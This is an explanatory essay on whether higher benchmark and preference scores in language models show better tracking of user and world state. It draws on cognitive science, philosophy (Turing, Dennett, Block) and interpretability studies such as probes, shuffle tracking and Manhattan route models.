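# Does better performance show better understanding? Output quality and state tracking in language models

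## What output quality, state tracking and understanding mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers and researchers compare them mostly by their output, measuring the share of exam questions a model gets right, the share of tasks it completes, and how often people prefer its replies to a rival's. These scores have risen fast, and researchers disagree about what the rise shows. A model may give better replies because it now has a more accurate internal account of the situation, because its phrasing has improved, or because it makes better use of an account that was already accurate.

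### One conversation, two replies

Suppose a woman tells a chat assistant that she applied for a job at her father's firm only to please him, and that she dreads getting an offer. A few messages later she writes, "They turned me down."

One reply might be, "Thank you for telling me. That's a lot to take in after so much waiting, and however you feel about it is fine. I'm here if you want to talk it through." This is kind and contains nothing false, but it would suit someone who had badly wanted the job just as well. Another reply might be, "So you won't have to refuse them. Would it help to work out what to tell your father?" This fits the woman who wrote, but it would hurt someone who had hoped for an offer.

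*Output quality* is how good a reply or action is by some score, such as a correct answer, a completed task, a human preference or a judge's rating. Which reply is better can depend on the score. A rater who sees only the last message may well prefer the first reply, while a rater who has read the whole conversation may prefer the second. The first reply has high *responsiveness*, meaning that it fits the latest message and reads as attentive. A reply can do this even if it doesn't rest on a correct account of the person.

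The *state* is the set of facts that the right next output depends on at a given moment. In chess, it is the position on the board. The *user's state* is whatever the user currently wants, believes, knows or feels that bears on the right reply. Here it includes relief about the job and perhaps some worry about the father. If the woman adds that her own employer has just closed and she now wishes the firm had taken her, her state has changed and the second reply becomes a bad one. *State tracking* means keeping a record of the state and updating it as such information arrives.

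A model can show its account in two ways. It can answer a direct question about whether the woman wanted the job, which is a *state report*. Or it can choose an output or a prediction that fits the state, as in the second reply, which is *state use*. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others "theory of mind". Papers on language models often call state report literal or explicit theory of mind, and state use functional or applied theory of mind. A model might do one without the other, for example by answering correctly that she dreaded an offer but still producing condolences.

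*Observable tracking* is a property of outputs alone. If we change only the woman's early message, so that she longs for the job, the reply should change. If we instead keep her original early message and reword the last one as "I didn't get it", the reply should stay the same in substance. The generic reply fails the first half of this test because it would fit both conversations. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to word meaning. If fluent speakers rely on certain properties of language to do a task, those properties causally determine their performance, and other properties don't affect it.

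Nobody can look up the correct state for a real user, so *When to Act, When to Wait* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate users. At each turn *t*, the model produced a message and a hidden state *h*ₜ, which recorded the simulated user's satisfaction, emotion and clarity about what they wanted. The assistant received the messages and its own earlier replies but not *h*ₜ, so it had to infer the state from the dialogue. Some simulated users said they were satisfied while their written "inner thoughts" showed that they were still confused about their own needs. A score based on what they said would have missed the confusion. The hidden state in such a study is itself text written by a model, so it is only a rough stand-in for a person's mind.

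### Three places to measure

An experimenter can examine the model's reply, its answers about the state, or its *internal activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, measured state report and state use on the same material. Their short stories describe someone tidying a room and moving objects between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. In the explicit version, the model had to name the place where an object ended up. In the implicit version, they gave the model no question and compared the probabilities it assigned to two continuations, one in which the character fetches the object from its current location and one in which she fetches it from somewhere else. Both versions depend on the object's location, but only the explicit one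 also requires the model to follow instructions and answer in the right format.

To look inside a model, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. For the job conversation, they would collect many conversations in which they know whether the user wanted the job, record the activations for each, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the held-out conversations means that the activations carry the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. The accuracy also depends on the choice of test cases. Drożdż and Heilbron recount that an influential 2021 study read the states of objects from a model's activations, and that later work traced most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases.

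An *intervention* is a change an experimenter makes to a model's input or internal activations to see whether the output changes. Swapping the woman's early message is an intervention on the input. An intervention on the activations could overwrite those from which a probe reads "did not want the job" with activations recorded from a conversation where the user did want it. If the reply then changes from practical help to sympathy, the model was using that information.

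How a model is tested affects how able it looks. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) tested models on grammar and concepts using prompted questions, sentence probabilities and readings of internal activity. The models looked more able on sentence probabilities than on prompted questions, and most able on readings of internal activity. Part of such a gain may come from the classifier used to read the activity, because it can learn some of the task itself from its labelled training examples.

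### How one score mixes two abilities

Suppose an experimenter has settled on a way to decide whether a model has the state right, for instance by its state report. The chance of a right output then splits into two parts:

P(right output) = P(state right) × P(right output | state right) + P(state wrong) × P(right output | state wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a model has the state right in 90% of conversations. It produces the right reply 60% of the time when it has the state right, and 30% of the time when it has the state wrong, either by luck or because a generic reply will do. Overall, it produces the right reply 57% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57). The table shows examples with different numbers.

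| Invented case | State right | Right output if state right | Right output if state wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Better use of the state | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Perfect tracking | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Poor tracking, good use | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Replies that suit any state | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Better use of the state raises the total by 18 points with tracking unchanged, whereas perfect tracking alone raises it by only 3. In the formula, each extra point of tracking adds 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 of a point to the total, and each extra point of use adds 0.9. A developer who saw the score rise from 0.57 to 0.75 would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had become better at tracking its users' states. The last two rows show that equal totals can come from very different levels of tracking. In the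 final row, tracking has no effect on the score, as with the warm, generic reply.

These conditional probabilities do not show that the state caused the output. In an invented example, half of all conversations are easy and half are hard. The model has the state right in 90% of the easy conversations and gives the right reply in 80% of them; in the hard ones the figures are 50% and 20%. Within each half, the reply is right equally often whether or not the state is. Pooling the two halves gives a right reply in 59% of the conversations where the state is right and in 30% of those where it is wrong. This gap comes entirely from the difficulty of the conversations, though it looks like evidence that the model uses the state. An experimenter can test whether the state matters by supplying the *oracle state*, the correct state written into the input so that the model need not infer it. Someone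 who read the 59% causally would expect the share of right replies across all conversations to rise from 50% to 59%, but in this example it stays at 50%.

### Single and double dissociation

A *dissociation* is a finding that one ability is high or improves while another is low or does not improve. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers study which abilities survive a brain injury to learn how the mind is organised. In a single dissociation, a patient fails at one task and performs normally, or much better, at another. The second task may simply be easier, as Damasceno (2010) points out in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, so a single dissociation does not establish that the tasks depend on different mental components.

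In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger pattern, the double dissociation. One patient does well on task I and badly on task II, and a second patient, with an injury elsewhere in the brain, shows the reverse. The philosopher Martin Davies illustrates it with two patients in *Double Dissociation* (2010). After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. On its own, his case fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and more. A later patient, KF, who had suffered a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard of the case, he called it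 theoretically impossible. Opinion shifted towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

Such a reversal can still mislead. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes two hypothetical patients who have lost different amounts of one shared resource, such as attention. One retains 75% of it and the other 30%. Scores on task A fall in proportion to the loss, while scores on task C hold up until about 30% of the resource has gone, then drop steeply. The first patient therefore does better on C than on A, and the second better on A than on C, although they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost. Davies, following Shallice, instead compares the patients with each other on each task, and requires the first to score higher than the second on one task and lower on the other. Different amounts of a single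 resource cannot produce that pattern if having more of it never makes performance worse. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) states the general principle that if a change of conditions raises one measure and lowers another, the two cannot both rise steadily with a single underlying source.

A double dissociation rules out one family of explanations, but it does not prove that two separate systems exist. Davies treats the step from double dissociation to separate components as an inference to the best available explanation. Two tasks might share all their components and still show a double dissociation if one relies more on the first component and the other on the second. Unreliable tests also produce gaps between scores by chance, so Bates and colleagues check how closely two measures normally correlate before counting a gap as unusual.

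With language models, the comparison is between different models, or between one model before and after training. Drożdż and Heilbron compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model family, before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised scores on the explicit question by up to 52.4 percentage points. It brought no general improvement on the implicit measure, where the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Most of this is a single dissociation, in which one measure improves and the other doesn't. We therefore can't infer that a model tracks better because it answers better. But the result doesn't show that there are two separate mechanisms, since base models have little practice at answering questions in any form.

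In Qian and colleagues' simulated dialogues, two models ranked in opposite orders on two scores. When the simulated user's profile was complete but hidden from the assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.83 on average satisfaction and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.70. But Llama scored higher, 7.58 to 5.23, on how far the replies helped users become clear about what they wanted. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and neither score measures state tracking directly. Still, if the gaps are larger than the noise, the two models can't be ranked on a single scale of "good replies".

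### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that language in concrete situations, where limited memory, distraction and error interfere. He added that speakers' own reports about their competence may be wrong, and the same caution applies to a model's state reports. Developmental psychologists have applied the distinction to infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this to mean that babies have the knowledge but poor motor control hides it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the two terms without presupposing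 a human kind of knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes by cheating or a competent student fails because of anxiety.

Where to find competence in a language model is less settled. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) places it in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text and treats prompted answers as performance, while *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* looks for it in internal activity. *Understanding* a user, as meant here, requires at least the competence to track that user's state across many conversations, including unfamiliar ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that passing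 or failing one test does not settle whether a model has such a capacity. Some researchers hold that good enough performance over a wide enough range would establish it. Others reply that a system could produce the right outputs by the wrong means, with a giant lookup table as the extreme case. Still others doubt that "understanding" names a single capacity.

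## The case that good performance shows understanding

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Turing (1950), is an early source of the view that good enough performance establishes understanding. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a question about a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

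The interrogator may raise almost any subject, so a machine could not do well with only a stock of pleasant phrases. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a move in a chess endgame, where the right move depends on the position of three pieces. Resembling a person matters more in the game than accuracy. The sample answer to the sum comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes. He also granted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, so failure would not settle the matter as success would.

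Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, generalised this view. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics or, more easily, from its design. For people, we mostly use what he called the intentional stance. We treat the person as a rational agent, work out what they ought to believe and want given their situation, and predict that they will act on those beliefs to get what they want. The same strategy lets us predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. For Dennett, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". He considered belief an objective matter because the predictions either come true or don't. On his account, even a thermostat is a believer in a modest sense, though the strategy yields very few predictions about it.

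One of his rules is to attribute to a system every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The woman who applied to her father's firm did so only to please him. An assistant that has received her early message, and whose purpose is to help her, ought to believe that she dreaded an offer. On this account, the assistant has that belief, whatever its activations look like, if attributing it correctly predicts what the assistant writes when the firm rejects her, when she asks for help with a message to her father, and when her own employer closes.

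On this view, understanding is a reliable disposition to respond correctly. A disposition includes what a system would do in conversations that haven't happened, so one good reply is little evidence of understanding. The all-purpose condolence fails this standard, just as it failed the test for observable tracking. When a model scores well but still misreads its users, a supporter of the view can answer that the test sampled too few situations. The dispute then depends on whether a system could respond correctly across a wide range of situations without tracking the state internally, which is provably impossible for some tasks.

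### Why some tasks cannot be done without the state

Suppose a user mentions *n* yes/no facts early in a conversation. Each is equally likely to go either way, and none is a clue to the others. The later messages don't repeat them, and the right final answer depends on all of them. A system that has discarded the early messages has to guess. It has a 1/2 chance on each fact, so its chance of getting all of them right is

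1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 1/2ⁿ

If each fact has two equally likely values, the chance of guessing all of them correctly is 1 in 1,024 for ten facts and about one in a million for twenty. A system that keeps succeeding with twenty facts must have retained them in some form.

The argument also covers a system that retains only some of the information. If its memory has room for *k* yes/no facts, it can be in at most 2ᵏ conditions when the question arrives. It gives one set of answers in each condition, so it can be fully right for at most 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. With room for 15 of 20 facts, its best chance of being fully right is 1/32 if all combinations are equally likely. Answering at random doesn't raise this limit, but the limit is higher when some combinations are more likely than others. If 90% of users would give the same answer on each of ten facts, a system that always picks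 the common answer gets all ten right 35% of the time.

Real conversations rarely have a single right reply, but Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for uncertain outcomes. Suppose two conversations both end with "They turned me down", one from the woman who dreaded an offer and one from a woman who longed for it. The system must bet on whether the user would welcome practical help with telling her father, and the chance that she would is 90% for the first woman and 10% for the second. A system whose memory is the same after both conversations must make the same bet in both, so it wins half the time on average. A system that distinguishes them can win 90% of the time. The first system's success rate is therefore 44% below the best achievable rate (1 − 0.5/0.9).

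More generally, if one chance is at least γ above one half and the other at least γ below, merging them reduces the achievable success by at least a fraction 2γ/(1 + 2γ), multiplied by the share of tests that involve such a merged pair. Good average performance on those tests therefore rules out a memory that often merges such pairs, but it doesn't show how fine-grained the memory is. Nayebi also constructs two environments with different underlying probabilities where the best bets are always the same. A system could bet perfectly in both while knowing only which outcome is more likely. To recover the probabilities, a tester has to offer the same bet at many different odds.

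### What multi-step goals require

A theorem from Google DeepMind concerns a different kind of knowledge, that of how the world changes when a system acts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) imagine a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the repair is likely to fail, a competent robot goes to find the engineer. Its choice reveals which option is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices reveal the probabilities behind them.

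The paper's agent acts in a world with finitely many states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It sees the current state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A *world model*, in the paper's sense, is an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another.

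To find the probability *P* that a given action in a given state has a given result, the experimenter sets the agent an either-or goal. It must try the action *m* times, and it succeeds if either at most *k* of the tries have that result or more than *k* do. The agent has to commit itself to one of these options with its opening move. When *k* is small, "more than *k*" is the safer option, and when *k* is large, "at most *k*" is safer. The experimenter repeats the question for each *k* and notes where the agent's choice switches, which will be close to *m* × *P*. If the switch comes at about 7 out of 20 tries, *P* is about 0.35. The error of the resulting estimate is at most

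√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24 when the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, and 0.07 when it can handle 101. An agent that succeeds more often, or at longer goals, must therefore encode a more accurate model, however its developers built or trained it. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

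A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is often said to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it establishes only that the controller follows a fixed rule, which could prescribe the same action in every state. Their own theorem also has limits. They can construct an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes and acts perfectly whatever the probabilities are, so such an agent needs no world model. A chat assistant whose raters judge each reply by its immediate effect may be closer to this agent than to one that plans far ahead. Their theorem also shows that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent consults one when it plans. Finally, the theorem applies to an agent that sees the current state, whereas an assistant has to infer what its user wants.

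*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world. The goals in the proof refer to the world's true states, including those the agent can't see, so the agent can reach a goal without knowing it. After the opening choice, the agent can pursue these goals optimally by moving at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent could act optimally without knowing the underlying world. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that an assistant must work out a user's hidden feelings to earn visible signs of approval.

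The demand for competence at every goal is also very strong. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider imperfect agents whose choice depends only on the goal and the current state. They prove that for any δ below 1, some sufficiently long goal breaks the guarantee. They instead propose guarantees for single transitions, such as the login step that a whole web task may depend on. An agent can be accurate about those steps and quite wrong about others that its successes never involve. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can certify an agent's accuracy only for parts of the world the tester already knows.

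### Two algorithms for tracking shuffled objects

These theorems do not establish what a trained language model computes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models on a task that depends on the state at every step. The model reads a series of shuffles of three or five objects and gives the order of the objects after each shuffle. Many other state-tracking problems reduce to shuffles of five objects, so the task is a useful stand-in for them. The researchers generated a million series of 100 shuffles and used 90% of them for training. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and also trained GPT-2 models.

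A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers. Applying the shuffles in order, one per layer, would take about 100 layers, far more than these models have. The models instead learned one of two shorter methods. As an example, three objects start in the order ABC and go through four shuffles, which swap the first two places, then the last two, then the first two again, then the last two again.

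The *associative algorithm* merges neighbouring shuffles:

1. It combines the shuffles in pairs. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, so each pair amounts to "move the front object to the back".
2. It combines the results. Moving the front object to the back twice turns ABC into CAB, which is the final order.

Each layer doubles the number of consecutive shuffles combined into one, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. Until the end, the model holds these combined shuffles rather than the order of the objects at each moment.

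The *parity-associative algorithm* starts with a shortcut:

1. It works out whether the shuffles add up to an odd or an even number of swaps. Here there are four, an even number. This leaves ABC, BCA and CAB as possible orders and rules out ACB, BAC and CBA.
2. It combines stretches of the series, much as in the associative algorithm, to find the remaining information. This picks out CAB from the three.

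Li and colleagues first predicted what the associative, parity-associative, step-by-step and fully parallel methods would each look like inside a model. They then trained probes on every layer to read the final order and whether the number of swaps was odd or even. In both the associative and parity-associative models, the accuracy of the order probe rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the stretch of swaps covered. In the parity-associative models, a probe could also tell odd from even at fairly early layers, whereas in the associative models it could do so only at the last layer or not at all.

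The researchers also tested whether the models used this information. They ran each model on a series whose first shuffle had been changed so that the final order was different. At one layer, they then replaced the activations for the opening part of the series with those from the original run, and measured how far the output moved back towards the original answer. In the associative models, the opening part had to be exponentially longer at deeper layers to restore that answer, because each layer had carried the information further along the series. In the parity-associative models, some replacements restored part of the answer but left the odd-or-even part wrong. Both kinds of test sorted the models into the same two groups and produced no evidence of the step-by-step or fully parallel methods. However, matching a predicted pattern doesn't prove that a model runs exactly that algorithm.

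This is strong support for the behavioural view, because models that had to give the right state learned to compute it, and their answers depended on the computation. But you couldn't tell from a good score which algorithm a model had learned, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one it learned. Models were close to perfect on series up to about the length they had trained on. Beyond that their accuracy fell steeply, though the associative models generally stayed accurate for longer. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either algorithm for situations described in ordinary language.

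### Tracking objects in ordinary stories

The tidying stories of Drożdż and Heilbron are closer to ordinary language, and they allow a comparison with people. The simplest story has one object and one place, and the hardest has four of each. The researchers tested 48 native English speakers on the four easier levels, giving them 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond. For each task, they excluded anyone who scored below 50%. The remaining participants were right 75.3% of the time when naming the object's location and 79.3% when choosing between two continuations. On the naming task, their accuracy fell from 87.2% at the easiest level to 65.0% at the hardest they faced. The number of things to track explained the fall, while how recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

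Accuracy at choosing between continuations, where guessing gives 50%, rose in the Pythia family from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million. Earlier work used a more artificial task, in which objects move between numbered boxes, and found reliable tracking only in models with billions of parameters and heavy training on code. Two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored close to 100% at every level of difficulty, so the test is too easy to distinguish between the stronger models released since.

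A model might do well here without following the story, simply because keys often go in boxes. To check, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard" and with unlikely items such as a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, but their accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points, so word association is an unlikely explanation. The models could still be using a different shortcut. In every example story printed for the naming task, the answer is the place named in the last sentence where the object moves. A model could find that sentence and copy the place without keeping track of the rest of the room.

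Some models do seem to look things up in this way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the numbered boxes again. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". If CodeLlama-13B kept a running record, its activations at that point should show where every object is. Probes for the location of each object were right less than 30% of the time on objects that the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90%, where chance was 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the question is clear. They report similar results for Llama-3.1-70B.

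This is consistent with the argument about *n* facts, which shows that the information must reach the answer. A language model can go back to the earlier text as long as that text remains in its input. A supporter of the behavioural view can add that an account assembled on demand is as good as a running one if it gives the same answers. In these models, it didn't always give the same answers. They handle removal by marking the object as something not to name, without linking that mark to the box the object came from. Tang and colleagues used this to predict errors that existing tests had missed, and then confirmed them in the models' output. Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee a coherent model of a whole domain. Drożdż and Heilbron cite navigation models that made nearly perfect predictions but had spatially incoherent internal maps.

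### Tasks that a system can do without the state

The necessity argument applies only to tasks that a system can't do well without tracking the state. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. A score is therefore evidence of tracking only to the extent that it exceeds the best score a system could get with no information about the state. With random shuffles of five objects, such a system would give the right final order 1 time in 120, so a high score is strong evidence. But when the task is to give advice or sympathy, such a system may do almost as well as one that knows the state perfectly.

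Suppose raters give an all-purpose kind reply 7 points out of 10 whatever the user feels. They give a reply tailored to the user's state 8 points if it fits and 3 if it doesn't. If a model reads the state correctly with probability *p* and can't tell when it is wrong, its tailored replies average 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p* points, which is more than 7 only if *p* is above 0.8. A model that reads three users in four correctly would average 6.75 with tailored replies, so it would score higher by giving everyone the all-purpose reply. Even a model that reads every user correctly would gain only one point by tailoring its replies.

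## The case that good performance can hide a poor internal model

An all-purpose kind reply can score well because the score hardly depends on the user's state. Some critics of the behavioural view go further and argue that a system can do well even at tasks that depend heavily on the state and still lack a good internal account of it. The best-known argument for this concerns an imaginary machine, but researchers have since looked for the same gap in real neural networks.

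### A machine that looks up every reply

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, discusses a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by matching key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might answer, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The answer seems attentive, but the program would give it whether the father was alive or dead. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. Block concluded that human judges are too easily fooled for their verdicts to define intelligence. He also considered a stricter definition, the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of messages, and argued that even this is not enough.

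Block's counterexample is a machine that stores conversations. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a vast team of programmers could in principle list them all and keep those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator types.

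Block held that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. The processing need not resemble ours, but it must not be of certain kinds, such as looking everything up. Block would, for example, call Martians with quite different minds intelligent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the machine "Blockhead" and treats it as a standard example in debates about language models.

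Nobody could build Block's table-lookup machine. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) estimates that the interrogator could type about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ different messages in a single turn, even with a limit of 500 characters and mostly common words. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how much information space and time can hold and carry. Shieber's summary of the result, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), says that no memorising machine could pass a test longer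 than a few seconds.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, since his target was a definition of intelligence. A defender of the definition could add a requirement that the system avoid this explosion in size. But that requirement is about how the system works inside, so adding it concedes Block's point. Shieber accepts that passing a Turing test does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that the test can still show whether the further conditions hold. On this view, a long, successful conversation is good evidence of intelligence because a lookup table large enough to produce it is physically impossible.

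McDermott also doubted that the machine would be unintelligent. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Software could then compute and store the program's reply to every possible conversation in advance, without anyone imagining what Aunt Bertha would say. The resulting table would be a faster version of the original program, and McDermott saw no reason to deny it whatever mental states we granted the original. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument for a different reason, holding that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters here, rather than the nature of its processes.

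Block's machine keeps track of its user. Its place in the table depends on every message so far, so it meets the requirement that early information reach the answer. But nothing in it connects one conversation to another. If the woman from the job example writes "I didn't get it" instead of "They turned me down", the machine turns to a different set of stored conversations, and it replies well only because the programmers covered that wording too. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar point about a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12. A real model has far too little memory to cover every wording separately. If it has no single representation of the state that all the wordings lead to, it should treat some equivalent conversations differently, and an experimenter can look for that.

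### One state, many histories

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. It applies to worlds with a finite number of states, in which each legal move leads to exactly one next state. Many board games fit this description, and so does driving through a city by turn-by-turn directions, where the state is the current intersection and the destination.

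The test rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. Once we merge states that don't differ in what can follow them, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. For example, two taxis with the same destination that reach the same corner by different routes can legally make the same turns from then on. If two histories lead to different states, at least one continuation is legal after only one of them.

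A serious fault in a model may show up only over a long continuation, so checking its next move can miss it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A program that was right about every move in every position would have recovered the rules completely, but a program can be right about nearly every move without having recovered any of the rules.

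The researchers therefore compare longer continuations, using two metrics:

- *Sequence compression* uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model passes if it allows the same continuations after both.
- *Sequence distinction* uses two histories that lead to different states, and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. *Recall* is the share of these that the model also allows after the first and not after the second. *Precision* is the share of the model's own distinctions between the two histories that are correct.

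A language model gives every possible next step a nonzero probability, so the researchers count a step as allowed if its probability is above 1%. To test compression on the street map, they sample 30 continuations that the model allows after one of two histories. The model fails the test if it disallows any of them after the other history.

These are the two halves of observable tracking. Rewording the woman's last message tests compression, and changing her early message tests distinction. Vafa and colleagues consider every possible continuation in both tests, while people testing chat assistants usually look at one reply.

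### A route planner without a map

Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi journeys into directions such as "north, east" and trained models from scratch to predict the next direction, using no other data. One model learned from the shortest routes between two points, another from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering. The models had either 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters.

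All three models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of start and destination were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection from the models' activations in more than 90% of cases. The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

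| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | almost 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The first two models mostly failed the compression test, which checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent, and they broke down after a few detours. The third model handled detours far better but still failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100% on compression when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so its inconsistencies appear only in longer continuations.

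Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, using an algorithm that drew real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a model's route required it. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map had streets that ran in physically impossible directions and crossed over others. To test whether occasional mistakes by a model with a correct map could explain this, the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the rate the model made them. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

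These were small models trained on very narrow data. The first had seen drivers take only the best route, so each detour put it in a situation unlike anything in its training. Even so, a driver with an accurate map could recover from a wrong turn without having practised wrong turns, and this model could not. The models' size and narrow training are a better reason not to generalise from this failure to other models. The model trained on random wandering did much better, and the choice of training data made an even larger difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and continued to play almost perfectly after detours. Learning to predict the next step can therefore produce a coherent model of a world, at least as far as these metrics can detect.

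The new metrics use only the models' outputs, so a supporter of the behavioural view can again answer that the first tests sampled too few situations. Still, the experiment undermines confidence in a narrow test, even one on which a model is right almost every time.

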